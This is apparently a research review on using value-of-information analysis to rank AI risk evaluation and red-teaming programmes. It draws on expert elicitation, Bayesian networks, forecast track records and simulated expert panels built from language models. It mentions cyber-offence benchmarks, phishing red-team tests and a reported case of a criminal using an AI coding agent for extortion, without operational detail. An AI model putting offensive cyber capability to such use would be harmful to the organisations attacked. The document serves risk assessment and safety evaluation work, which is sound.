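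Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the trial results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which is the change that a result with a likelihood ratio of about two-thirds would produce.

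Such a small change is reasonable, since an attacker needs more than laboratory skill and newer models may be more helpful. The trial may not have caused all of the change, because participants had also seen one another's forecasts.

### Adding incident reports

Analysts can update an estimate of yearly attacks in much the same way. Suppose an expert expects four AI-assisted attacks on hospitals a year, and analysts give her estimate the same weight as half a year of data, which would be two attacks in six months. A database then records 12 attacks in a year. The new estimate is (2 + 12)/(0.5 + 1) ≈ 9.3 attacks a year.

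If only half of all attacks reach the database, a year of records counts as half a year of complete data, and the estimate becomes (2 + 12)/(0.5 + 0.5) = 14. The analysts need an estimate of the reporting rate, which may have to come from experts too. If AI use is also hard to detect, they need a second estimate, of the share of AI-assisted attacks that investigators recognise as such.

A single incident can still show that something is possible. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a month. Any expert who had given that a probability of zero would have to raise the estimate. But the case doesn't show how many other criminals tried the same thing and failed, so it is a poor basis for estimating a success rate.

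### Joining the evidence in a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, called nodes, joined by arrows. Each node has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes pointing to it. Jackson and colleagues propose using these networks to decide when AI-assisted cybercrime has become an unacceptable risk, and use phishing as their example.

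Suppose the central node is whether a model can write phishing emails as well as an expert criminal. A panel gives this a 30% probability before seeing any test results. Arrows lead from it to two kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Probability if the model has the skill | Probability if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model passes a red-team phishing test | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Reported phishing losses rise sharply | 60% | 30% | 2 |

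The prior odds are 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. If the model passes the test, the odds rise to 1.71, a probability of 63%. If reported losses also rise sharply, the odds reach 3.43, or 77%.

A third arrow leads to the chance that an employee falls for an email, which the experts put at 20% if the model has the skill and 8% if it doesn't. The evidence raises the overall chance from 11.6% to 17.3%. A funder can see which piece of evidence caused the change and recalculate if someone disputes a number in the table.

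Jackson and colleagues suggest turning an expert's confidence into an equivalent number of observations, like the effective sample size of a Beta prior, so that field data gradually outweigh the expert's estimate as they accumulate. This works only if the experts' confidence is justified. Where experts have answered seed questions, their scores would be a better guide to how many observations each estimate should count as.

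Networks quickly become hard to fill in as causes are added. A node with five yes-or-no causes needs probabilities for 32 combinations, and one with ten needs them for 1,024. Standard networks also can't contain loops, such as better attacks leading to better defences, which then change the attacks. Analysts can get round this by giving each year its own set of nodes, but then they have to estimate many more numbers.

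### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the panel in the phishing example had read the red-team result before giving its estimate, and had correctly given 63% instead of 30%. If the analysts then used 63% as the prior and updated on the same result again, they would count the test twice and get 87%.

Analysts can easily count the same evidence twice, because structured elicitation often begins with a file of the available evidence. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues point out that expert judgement necessarily relies on the same tests and incidents that analysts want to combine it with. They conclude that nobody has yet settled how to select and combine expert judgement, test results and incident data.

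The simplest safeguard is to give the evidence file a closing date. Analysts treat everything in the file as already reflected in the prior and update only on evidence that arrives later. Where possible, they can also ask for estimates before and after the experts read a major result, to see how much weight the experts gave it. Famous incidents are harder because the experts already know about them. For those, analysts should accept the experts' current estimate and leave the incident out of the calculation.

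Two pieces of evidence can also overlap without any expert being involved. The red-team test and the rise in reported losses have a combined likelihood ratio of 8 only if they are independent once we know whether the model has the skill. If the red-teamers copied their emails from the attacks behind those losses, the true ratio could be much closer to 4. Analysts can add an arrow between the two nodes, but someone then has to estimate how strongly the two are linked.

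Combining several experts' estimates can repeat the error on a larger scale. Suppose ten experts have each read the same report of 20 trials, so each opinion is worth 20 trials. Together, the opinions are still worth only 20 trials. If the analysts add them up and treat them as worth 200, the next 100 trials will receive one-third of the weight in the new estimate instead of five-sixths.

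## How do the probabilities produce a ranking of testing programmes?

By this stage, the analysts have a probability for each danger and a range around it. To rank tests, they also need to know how much each result would improve someone's decision, and whether the improvement is worth the price. Simply testing whatever the risk model is most uncertain about ignores both of these factors.

### Why the biggest uncertainty may not deserve a test

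Organisers who vary one input at a time to choose a panel's questions are doing a simple sensitivity analysis. Murray and colleagues suggest using the same method to direct assessment effort. Analysts would look for the input whose uncertainty most raises the top of the estimated risk range, and for the expert disagreement that most affects the result.

An input can have a large effect on a risk without affecting what anyone should do about it. In the earlier example of about 200 attacks a year, each costing about $1m if it succeeds, the success rate had the most influence on the expected loss. But if the only decision is whether to buy a $30m safeguard that stops every attack, nobody needs to measure the success rate, because the loss is $22m even when the number of attacks, the success rate and the cost per success are all at the top of their ranges. If the safeguard costs $12m, the success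 rate is worth investigating, because any rate above 6% would justify the purchase.

An input can also account for most of the uncertainty about the total without affecting the choice. Suppose a laboratory can afford one of two safeguards at the same price. Safeguard A stops 30% of attacks. Safeguard B is newer, and experts think it equally likely to stop 20% or 45%. There may be 100 attacks next year or 1,000. The number of attacks accounts for most of the uncertainty about total damage, but B stops more than A on average (32.5%) however many there are, so a better estimate of that number would not change the choice. Testing B could change it, because the laboratory would switch to A if it learned that B stops only 20%.

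Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou (2021), in *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity*, study the same problem for engineers who must either accept a structure or pay to strengthen it. They show that if the inputs are independent, a standard sensitivity index usually ranks them correctly for this kind of choice. The index doesn't show how much more useful one input is to learn than another, or whether any of them is worth investigating. In one comparison, learning the value of a strongly influential input was worth twice as much as learning that of a weaker one when the structure's chance of failure was at the threshold for strengthening it, and 34 times as much when the chance of failure was ten times that threshold.

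The shortcut works for one purpose, which is estimating a number. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2017) explain in *Value of Information* that if that is the only aim, and the penalty for an error grows with its square, the input that contributes most to the variance is also the one most worth learning. An agency that wants an accurate figure for cybercrime losses can therefore rely on this kind of sensitivity analysis, but a funder who wants to help a laboratory decide about a safeguard needs a different calculation.

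### Three measures of what information is worth

Let L(d) be the loss from taking action d, which depends on facts nobody yet knows. E[...] means the average over those facts, using current probabilities, and min means the figure for the best available action. Before any research, the best a decision-maker can do is min E[L(d)]. Decision analysts compare this with what she could achieve if she knew more:

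- The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the gain from learning everything relevant before acting: min E[L(d)] − E[min L(d)].
- The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the gain from learning one input x exactly: min E[L(d)] − Eₓ[min E[L(d) | x]].
- The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the gain from seeing the result y of a particular study: min E[L(d)] − Eᵧ[min E[L(d) | y]].

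In the last two formulas, the decision-maker picks the best action for each possible value of x or y, and the analysts then average over those values. None of the three quantities can be negative for someone who uses information well, since she can always choose the action she would have taken without it.

Real tests are imperfect, so EVSI is the measure to use for ranking. The other two measures are easier to calculate and give upper limits on it. *Estimating the Expected Value of Sample Information across Different Sample Sizes*, a 2018 statistics paper, recommends always calculating EVPPI first as a screen. If learning a quantity exactly would be worth $200,000, no study of that quantity is worth $1m, however well designed.

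### A test for a dangerous model

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory is about to release a model that may be dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model without protection would cost $100 million. A fully effective safeguard costs $10 million, whether or not the model needs it. A test raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones.

Without the test, the laboratory should buy the safeguard if the probability of danger is above 10%, which is the cost of the fix divided by the cost of failure. Straub and colleagues use the same threshold. What the test adds depends on where the laboratory starts:

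| Probability of danger | Best choice without the test | Probability after an alarm | Probability after a clean result | Value of the test | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Safeguard (cost 10) | 92% | 25% | 0 | 4 |
| 20% | Safeguard (cost 10) | 67% | 5% | 3.6 | 8 |
| 2% | Release (expected cost 2) | 14% | 0.5% | 0.46 | 1.8 |

At 20%, the laboratory would buy the safeguard after an alarm and release the model unprotected after a clean result. Alarms occur 24% of the time, so the safeguard costs 2.4 on average. The test misses a dangerous model 4% of the time, which adds 4 to the average cost. The total is 6.4, compared with 10 for always buying the safeguard, so the test saves 3.6.

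If a model has a 60% chance of being dangerous before the test, a clean result still leaves a 25% chance. The laboratory should buy the safeguard whatever the test shows, so the test is worth nothing. A funder who ranked these models by risk would waste money by testing this one first.

The same arithmetic works for any probability p. If the laboratory follows the test, its expected cost is

10 × [0.8p + 0.1(1 − p)] + 100 × 0.2p = 1 + 27p

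Without the test, its expected cost is 100p when p is at or below the 10% threshold and 10 when p is above it. The value of the test is therefore 73p − 1 below the threshold and 9 − 27p above it. This value peaks at 6.3 when p is 10% and falls to zero when p is about 1.4% or 33%. Outside that range, no result should change the decision.

This test is worth nothing at 60%, but perfect information would be worth 4 there, and a test that caught 99% of dangerous models would be worth 3.1. A large risk may therefore justify paying for a better test even when it doesn't justify running the existing one. The figures also depend on the safeguard. If it only halved the damage, the threshold would be 20% instead of 10%, and the probability at which testing is most valuable would rise with it.

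### What disagreement does to the value of a test

Suppose one expert gives the model a 2% chance of being dangerous and another gives 38%.

| Probability used | Value of the test |
|---|---|
| 2% (first expert) | 0.46 |
| 38% (second expert) | 0 |
| 20% (arithmetic mean) | 3.6 |
| 10% (geometric mean of odds) | 6.3 |

Neither expert would pay much for the test, because each already has a fairly firm view of what the laboratory should do. The expert at 2% would release the model. The expert at 38% would buy the safeguard even after a clean result, which would only lower her estimate to 12%. A funder who listens to both should pay several times as much as either expert would, because the funder doesn't know which of them is right and the test can settle whether to release the model or buy the safeguard.

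Analysts therefore need to pool the experts' probabilities before they value the test. If they value the test separately for each expert and average the results, they get 0.23. This mistake is easy to make with the usual simulation, which draws one expert at a time.

The pooling rule also affects how much a test is worth. The geometric mean of odds gives the lower estimate of danger but makes the test worth about 75% more, because that estimate, 10%, is almost exactly the laboratory's threshold. If two programmes change places in the ranking when the analysts switch rules, the funder should treat them as tied.

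Disagreement between experts makes a test more valuable only when their estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Two experts at 40% and 76% are as far apart as two at 2% and 38%, but both experts in the first pair would buy the safeguard, and at their mean of 58% the test is worth nothing. So the widest disagreement on a panel may not be the one to investigate.

Finding out which expert is right may also cost less than testing the model, since a small study of why they disagree might cost far less than a year of red-teaming. If the funder thinks each expert's account is equally likely to be correct, learning which one is correct would be worth 4, slightly more than the test. There is an even chance that the 2% account would be confirmed, in which case the laboratory would release the model at an expected cost of 2 instead of paying 10.

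### Prices and budgets

Subtracting the price gives a programme's net value. At a price of 1, the test in the example is worth buying only if the probability of danger lies between about 2.7% and 30%, a narrower range than before.

A list in order of net value still doesn't tell a funder with a fixed budget what to buy. Suppose the budget is $3m:

| Programme | Price | Value | Net value | Value per dollar |
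|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber red-teaming | $3m | $7m | $4m | 2.3 |
| Biology uplift study | $2m | $5m | $3m | 2.5 |
| Phishing trial | $1m | $3m | $2m | 3 |
| Coding benchmark | $0.5m | $2m | $1.5m | 4 |

The reliable method is to compare every affordable combination of programmes. Ten programmes have only 1,024 combinations, which a computer can check immediately. Cyber red-teaming has the highest net value of any single programme and would use up the budget, but the biology study and the phishing trial together cost the same and are worth more, at $8m. Buying in order of value per dollar gives a worse result than either, because the funder would take the benchmark and the phishing trial, worth $5m, and could not afford anything else.

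The same calculation can help whoever sets the budget decide whether to increase it. With another $0.5m, the funder could add the benchmark to the biology study and the phishing trial and gain a further $2m of value.

### Tests that overlap

The table assumes that the value of running several programmes equals the sum of their separate values, which is often false. Straub and colleagues point out that the separate values of learning several inputs can sum to more than the value of learning them all together.

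Two teams might offer the same kind of test, with unrelated errors, for the earlier model that had a 20% chance of being dangerous. One test is worth 3.6, but both together are worth only 5.8. If each costs 2.5, one test has a net value of 1.1 and the two together have a net value of 0.8. If the teams use the same methods and make the same mistakes, the second test adds nothing.

Two tests can also be worth more than the sum of their separate values. At a 60% chance of danger, either test alone is worthless because one clean result would lower the probability only to 25%, still above the threshold. Two clean results would lower it to 7%, below the threshold, so the pair is worth 1.1. A funder who values programmes one at a time would reject both.

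The order of the tests matters too. At 20%, a further test could change the decision only after a clean result, because after an alarm the laboratory would keep the safeguard whatever the test found. Paying for the extra test only after a clean result raises the net value to about 1.4, which is higher than if the funder bought just one test or always bought both.

This seems to conflict with common advice. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), a policy paper led by staff of the European AI Office, recommends starting with cheap, unintrusive tests and moving to demanding ones if the results are inconclusive or worrying. The AI Security Institute works in a similar way. The expensive test should follow whichever result of the cheap test leaves the decision in doubt, so the advice suits a cheap test that rarely misses a danger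 but raises many false alarms. Suppose the cheap test flags 99% of dangerous models and half of safe ones, and the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A clean result lowers that chance to 0.2%, and the expensive test is then worth nothing. A flag raises it to 18%, and the expensive test is then worth 4.1.

### Repeated use and delay

A reusable test may be worth its cost even if a single use isn't. Suppose a benchmark costs $1m to build and $20,000 to run, and each model has a 2% chance of being dangerous. If the benchmark is as accurate as the test above, it is worth $460,000 per model. It therefore recovers its total cost by the third model, if scores have not reached the maximum by then.

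One finding can also inform many decisions. *Value of Information Analysis Applied to the Economic Evaluation of Interventions* compared programmes to reduce youth crime in 10,000 simulated draws. For each draw, it recorded how much better the best programme did than the one that was best on average. The average difference, €46,000 per adolescent, was the value of perfect information. For all 3,820 eligible adolescents, the total was €176m.

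That multiplication is valid only if the finding applies to every case. A study of how well novices turn written advice into laboratory work might inform a dozen release decisions, but a weakness that a red team finds in one model may inform only the decision about that model.

A result is worth less the later it arrives. If the costs in the worked example accrue evenly over a year and the test takes three months, the result can affect only the last nine months of costs, so its value falls from 3.6 to 2.7. If the developer also replaces the model after six months, the result is useful for only three months and its value is 0.9. This favours quick tests and counts heavily against trials whose results arrive after the models they used have been replaced.

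### How certain is the ranking?

Analysts also have to estimate how accurate each test is, and their estimates may be wrong. To account for this, they can run another Monte Carlo simulation that draws each test's accuracy from a range, and count how often each programme has the highest net value.

A simplified version with three programmes shows how the ranking works. The costs of release and of the safeguard are the same as before, and every test has a 10% false alarm rate. Each test has three equally likely detection rates, which gives 27 combinations, few enough to work through by hand. Amounts are again in millions of dollars.

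| Programme | Chance of danger | Price | Possible detection rates | Net value at each rate | Average net value | Chance of ranking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber red-teaming | 20% | 1 | 70%, 80%, 90% | 0.8, 2.6, 4.4 | 2.6 | 56% |
| Biology uplift study | 5% | 0.5 | 75%, 80%, 85% | 1.9, 2.2, 2.4 | 2.2 | 22% |
| Deception tests | 12% | 3 | 50%, 70%, 90% | −0.5, 1.7, 3.8 | 1.7 | 22% |

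Cyber red-teaming is the best choice on average, but there is a 44% chance that another programme is better. If the funder could learn the exact detection rates before choosing, it could avoid a wrong choice, and the average net value would rise from 2.6 to 3.4. Measuring the rates, for instance by having each team attack a model already known to be unsafe, is therefore worth up to about 0.8.

The chance of ranking first can mislead in other ways. Two programmes whose values always differ by only a few thousand dollars may swap places half the time, even though the difference is too small to matter. The programme most likely to come first also may not be the best to fund. If one programme is always worth $2m and another has a 70% chance of being worth $1m and a 30% chance of being worth $6m, the first ranks higher 70% of the time, but the second is worth $2.5m on average. Reports should therefore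 give each programme's expected value alongside its chance of coming first.

Changing the risk model is another way to check a ranking. In their workshop paper on AI risk models, Jackson and colleagues suggest that two models can give very different estimates of annual damage and still rank the available interventions in the same order, and the ranking may matter more for a decision. They also propose checking whether a model's variables keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the estimates.

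Two risk models can rank the risks in the same order but the tests in a different order. Suppose one model gives cyber a 30% chance of danger and biology 8%, and another halves both figures. Cyber is the larger risk in both. But under the first model, the test from the worked example is worth more for biology (4.8) than for cyber (0.9), while under the second it is worth more for cyber (5.0) than for biology (1.9). The analysts therefore have to rerun the whole calculation with each model and compare the resulting lists of tests.

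### Scoring tests on several criteria

All this requires a lot of numbers. A simpler method is multi-criteria scoring, in which people choose a set of criteria, give each a weight, score every programme and add up the weighted scores. It is quick, anyone can follow it, and it can include considerations that are hard to price.

Mougan and colleagues give sensible criteria for comparing tests but don't combine them into a single score. They judge how informative a test is by whether it is realistic, sensitive to changes in a model's ability, specific to the risk, and scientifically rigorous. They define a test's burden as the resources it needs and how far it intrudes on the developer's business. They then discard any test if another is at least as informative and less burdensome. The remaining tests form a Pareto frontier.

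They apply this to three ways of testing whether AI can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. HonestCyberEval is cheap but unrealistic, because it shows the model which pieces of code contain a planted flaw. If a model fails even then, that is reassuring, but evaluators learn little if it succeeds. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and seems to be the most expensive. All three have versions on the frontier, so the method rules none of them out, and Mougan and colleagues conclude that the final choice needs a value judgement informed by science. They expect a regulator might begin with HonestCyberEval and move up to the others if there were signs of higher risk.

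Adding up scores would force a choice, but it has a serious flaw. A high score on one criterion can make up for a zero on another, even when the zero should be fatal. Consider these scores out of 5:

| | Severity of the harm | Realism | Affordability | Chance of changing a decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber red-teaming | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 14 |
| Biology uplift study | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 13 |

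Cyber red-teaming ranks first even though hardly anyone would act on its results. Doubling the weight of the last column reverses the order, with 17 for biology and 15 for cyber, and the method provides no way to tell which weights are right. The value-of-information formulas avoid this problem because they multiply the chance of changing a decision by what the change would save, so a programme scores zero if either is zero.

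Scoring is still useful for cutting 50 proposals to 10, especially if the organisers first remove any test whose result could not affect a decision. For the final choice, even rough estimates of danger, accuracy and cost are probably more informative than a total of weighted scores.

### Failures that nobody listed

A more basic objection is that the formulas can value only results that someone has thought of. In some of the best red-teaming, skilled people try odd things to see what happens. The formulas assign this work no value, even though its most important finding may be a failure that was in nobody's risk model.

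Several sources support the objection. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that AI models routinely succeed and fail in ways people don't predict, and that it is often unclear how to look for failures that appear only in rare or critical situations. They call for new methods of testing for rare problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that standardised tests miss risks from using AI in new domains and for new tasks. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought many current risk models might capture only a lower bound on the total risk, because they cover a small part of what could go wrong.

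Defenders of the formulas can reply that the track record of exploratory work allows a rough estimate of its value. Suppose a funder looks back at 20 open-ended campaigns and finds that three uncovered a serious failure that nobody had listed. If fixing each failure avoided $10m of harm, and half would have been found in time anyway, a campaign was worth 15% × $10m × 0.5 = $750,000 on average. With so few campaigns, the true discovery rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%, which would put the value between about $160,000 and $1.9m.

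That range is too wide to place exploratory red-teaming precisely among other programmes, and past discoveries may be a poor guide to new kinds of model. It makes more sense to reserve perhaps 20% of the budget for exploratory work and to choose teams by what they have found before. Funders could require these teams to record every serious discovery and whether anyone had predicted it. After a few years, funders would have a better basis for changing the share, and the analysts could add the newly found failures to their risk models.

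Planning is also compatible with exploration. Sinha and colleagues recommend that red teams estimate, before they start, how valuable each part of an AI system is and how likely someone is to exploit it. These estimates narrow the search without determining in advance what the team will find.

### Harms with no common unit

The worked example measures every harm in dollars. Critics can object that nobody should add deaths, stolen money and damage to democracy together, and that doing so hides a moral judgement in a calculation.

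The usual reply is that a funder who picks one programme over another makes that judgement anyway. The study of youth crime stated its judgement explicitly, valuing each year free of criminal activity at €71,700. Anyone who disagrees with that figure can try another and see whether the result changes.

Funders can often rank tests without agreeing on the dollar value of preventing a death, by finding the value at which the order would switch. Suppose a cyber test and a biology test cost the same, and the cyber test would save an expected $4m while the biology test would save an expected half a life. The biology test ranks first for anyone who values preventing a death at more than $8m. If everyone involved puts the value well above $8m, or everyone puts it well below, their disagreement about the exact value doesn't change the ranking.

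This works less well for a harm such as a loss of political freedom, because people can't agree on a unit for it, let alone a price. In such cases it is more honest to keep separate lists, with tests for financial harm ranked in dollars and tests for lethal harm ranked in lives. The funder then openly decides how to divide the budget between the lists. The formulas still help within each list if the cost of acting on a result is measured in comparable terms.

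### Results that people ignore or misread

The formulas assume that the decision-maker responds correctly to every result. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise defines the value of information as the reduction in expected loss when someone uses the information optimally, but then allows for people giving it too much or too little weight.

If a laboratory might ignore the test, the analysts can multiply the test's value by the chance that the laboratory will act on the result. When the chance of danger is 20% and the laboratory would otherwise buy the safeguard, a 50% chance that it follows the test reduces the test's value from 3.6 to 1.8.

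A laboratory whose incentives differ from the public's is a harder case. Suppose it would bear only a fifth of the damage from a dangerous release, or 20 out of 100, but the whole cost of the safeguard. It will then buy the safeguard only if the probability of danger is above 50%. The test's value to society as a whole changes completely:

| Probability of danger | Value if the laboratory bears all the damage | Value if it bears a fifth |
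|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | −7.2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 13.6 |
| 2% | 0.46 | 0 |

If the probability of danger before testing is 20%, this laboratory would release the model unprotected unless the test raised an alarm, so the test prevents a much worse mistake. At 60%, the laboratory would have bought the safeguard without the test. The test then does harm, because the laboratory uses a clean result as an excuse not to buy the safeguard, even though a 25% chance of danger remains. Overconfident staff could make the same error without bad incentives. Analysts who assume ideal behaviour will miss both effects, so they should ask the experts what the laboratory would actually do after each result.

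According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies and governments rely in part on test results for highly consequential decisions about releasing models. How much they rely on the results probably varies between companies and between tests, and an outside funder will rarely know.

A funder can reduce this uncertainty before spending anything. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises test designers to specify which decisions depend on an evaluation before building it. They should also establish whether the results alone will determine those decisions, and whether experts will interpret them first. For a large grant, the funder could ask the laboratory to state in writing what it will do if the evaluation raises an alarm and what it will do if the result is clean. If the two answers are the same, the funder can decline to fund the evaluation.

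## How accurate are such estimates about AI, and can language models supply them?

The ranking of tests can be no better than the estimates that go into it. Some expert forecasts about AI are now old enough to check, but nearly all of them concern what AI systems can do rather than the harm people do with them.

### Forecasts that have come due

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions specialists and superforecasters about AI. Results exist for the first three of these forecasts and offer a partial check on the fourth:

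| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? (asked in 2022) | Specialists 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | Yes, in July 2025 |
| When will AI match a top team of virologists at laboratory troubleshooting? (asked in 2025) | Median specialist: after 2030 | Testing suggested that it already had in 2025 |
| What share of novices will finish three laboratory tasks with AI help? | Median virologist 40%, median superforecaster 16% | 5.2% |
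| What will the best AI score be on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, in 2026? | Median expert 14% | 33%, but on an earlier set of problems |

A score more than twice as high on similar problems suggests that the last forecast, 14%, was too low. The forecast is not strictly settled, because the newer problems may be harder.

Specialists did better than superforecasters on the capability questions from 2022. Across four of them (the Olympiad and scores on three benchmarks), superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and specialists gave 24.6%. These four results are closer to one observation than to four independent ones, because anyone who expected slow progress would have missed on all of them. In the laboratory trial, superforecasters did better than the virologists, whose estimates were much too high. Their estimates for novices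 working without AI were just as far off, so the virologists seem to have misjudged novices more than AI.

Both groups underestimated what AI systems could do alone and overestimated what people would achieve with AI in a laboratory. A risk model needs both kinds of estimate, so the two errors might partly cancel, but one trial is not much evidence for assuming they will. A panel with some members from each group seems safer.

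Estimates of actual harm have no comparable record. Murray and colleagues hope to change this by publishing predictions before cyber uplift studies report their results. One of their risk models also yields a prediction that outsiders could check. Once AI can solve every task in BountyBench, each ransomware gang that both steals and encrypts data should launch many more attacks, and firms that track cybercrime should be able to see the increase. But AI systems and attack rates both change constantly, so a rise would be hard to attribute to any one level of ability. Murray and colleagues suggest recording the best open and closed AI models at each date, since attackers can use either.

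For the rarest harms, waiting for outcomes does little to show which estimates are accurate. A decade without a deadly human-caused epidemic would barely distinguish a yearly chance of 0.3% from one of 1.5%, because such a decade is the most likely result in either case.

### Can a reviewer catch a bad estimate?

When no outcome is available, analysts can ask a specialist to look for mistakes. In SaferAI's test, one reviewer challenged all three false estimates among 12. The log that Murray and colleagues published shows how he responded:

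| Step in the attack | Original estimate | False estimate | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code on the victim's computers | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting the victim's data | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a serious obstacle for the attacker |

The organisers had warned him that the scenario might contain false values, which reviewers would not normally be told. The log covers only the three altered steps, so readers can't tell how many of the nine genuine estimates he also disputed. Someone who disputed six of the 12 estimates at random would catch all three false ones 9% of the time.

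Three successes are also too few to establish how often he would notice a mistake. A reviewer who spots only 37% of such errors would still spot three out of three 5% of the time. And he may not have realised how much the errors mattered. The two figures he called a little high more than double the chance of completing both steps, from 35% to 76.5%.

A better trial would give 20 reviewers a mix of genuine and altered estimates without warning them, and count false alarms as well as missed errors. Even that would not expose mistakes the reviewers share with the original panel, such as a belief that current models are worse at hacking than they are.

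### How quickly estimates expire

An accurate estimate about AI can become misleading within months, so expert estimates may be out of date soon after the panel finishes. The best published score on Cybench more than quadrupled in about a year and a half, and Murray and colleagues report that one risk model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work.

Estimates conditional on what AI can do stay useful longer than estimates for a particular date. Experts have to re-estimate how much damage AI-assisted attackers will do next year whenever a much better model appears. If they have instead estimated what the success rate would be if AI could solve a given task, for tasks of varying difficulty, analysts can look up the estimate for a harder task when a model learns to solve it. This is why SaferAI ties its estimates to benchmark tasks. But attackers and defenders also change. In their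 cyber study, Murray and colleagues took most of their figures for attacks without AI from the previous two or three years, and those figures will become outdated even if no new AI model appears.

Organisers could decide in advance what would make them repeat an elicitation. These triggers are a proposal, and nobody has tested them:

| Trigger | What to ask again |
|---|---|
| A model solves the hardest task the panel considered | Everything tied to that benchmark, using harder tasks |
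| A test result or incident count falls outside the panel's 90% range | That quantity and any that depend on it |
| A reason that several experts gave stops being true | The estimates that relied on it |
| A developer gives a model new tools or removes a safeguard | The steps that the change affects |
| Six months pass with none of the above | One short question to each expert: would you still give the same answers? |

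A single result outside a 90% range should not restart the whole process. If the organisers track 20 quantities, about two should fall outside their ranges even when the experts are perfectly calibrated. If the quantities are also independent, five or more would fall outside only 4% of the time, so it would be reasonable to reconvene the full panel after five misses.

Someone also has to watch for these triggers and pay to repeat the elicitation. Jackson and colleagues conclude that progress in AI risk modelling will depend partly on institutions that can maintain and update the models. A funder that pays for an elicitation but budgets nothing for revisions should expect to use its results only for the next round of grants.

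### Simulated panels of experts

Human panels are slow, so researchers have asked whether language models could answer in their place. A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026). Lorenz and Fritz replaced the whole panel, including the person who summarises the discussion, with a language model.

One model follows instructions to play five experts: a defensive security specialist, an analyst of malicious software, an AI security researcher, a threat analyst and a compliance officer. Each simulated expert receives the question and the evidence, and writes an estimate with reasons. The model then acts as mediator and summarises the spread of estimates and the main arguments without attribution. In the second round, each simulated expert reads this summary and revises or confirms its estimate. The final answer is the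 mean of these five estimates.

To test the method against known values, Lorenz and Fritz took published tables of AI agents' scores on three cyber benchmarks. They hid one score at a time and asked the simulated panel to estimate it from the rest. The table gives the correlation between the estimates and the true scores, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none. For the last column, the panel was given only the numbers, without the names or descriptions of the agents and benchmarks.

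| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench (10 agents, three kinds of task) | 0.92 | 0.94 | About 0.82 |
| Cybench (16 agents) | 0.87 | 0.95 | About zero or negative |
| CyberGym (12 agents) | Above 0.94 | Above 0.94 | 0.5 to 0.7 |

A revised version of the study reports correlations of 0.91 to 0.98.

Most of the improvement on Cybench came from learning which agents the scores belonged to. That is a sensible use of evidence, but it also shows that the question was fairly easy. The panel could see that one Claude model scored 38% and a later one 55%, and had to place another model relative to them. On BountyBench, guessing the average score for each kind of task gives a correlation of 0.79.

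A high correlation also doesn't guarantee accurate estimates, since estimates that were all double the true scores would still have a correlation of exactly 1 with them. The average errors are more informative. On Cybench they were 4.5 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 4.9 for Opus 4.1.

The models might have memorised the Cybench scores, since some were published before their training ended. Lorenz and Fritz checked by asking each model to recall the scores without seeing any others. The errors rose to 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1, so memorisation alone doesn't explain the results.

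The simulated experts were worse at estimating their own uncertainty, and their ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases. This matters more for a risk model than the correlation does, because ranges that are too narrow make further tests look less valuable than they are.

Persuasive reasons don't guarantee a good estimate either. To show how evidence improves the panel's reasoning, Lorenz and Fritz give the example of a simulated expert who judges GPT-4o to be "clearly stronger than o3-mini" and puts its Cybench score at about 30%, whereas Murray and colleagues put the score at 12.5%.

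### Comparing simulated and human panels

Benchmark scores can't show whether an estimate of real attacks is right, so Lorenz and Fritz also repeated human elicitations with language models. One was SaferAI's Cybench pilot, in which Group A thought AI would help malware writers a great deal and Group B was sceptical. The two groups' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 5.0 points, and Opus 4.1's, which were generally higher than Group A's, differed by 12.8.

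Lorenz and Fritz point out that GPT-5.1 was closer to one human panel than the two human panels were to each other. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the final answers of the other panel, Group B, came from two people. The panels differed by 16.6 points on average and GPT-5.1 differed from the closer panel by 5.0, so it must have differed from Group B by at least 11.6. Its estimates were close to one side of an unresolved dispute. Estimates from SaferAI's own simulated experts, by contrast, have tended to resemble those of the more conservative humans. A funder who chooses a language model may therefore unknowingly favour one side.

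A second comparison used the questions from SaferAI's ransomware study, which nine human experts had answered. (Fritz is a co-author of that study, so the two teams are not fully independent.) Some of the answers about a model able to solve the hardest benchmark task were very far apart:

| Median after the second round | Without AI | Humans | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
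| Attempts per attacker each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

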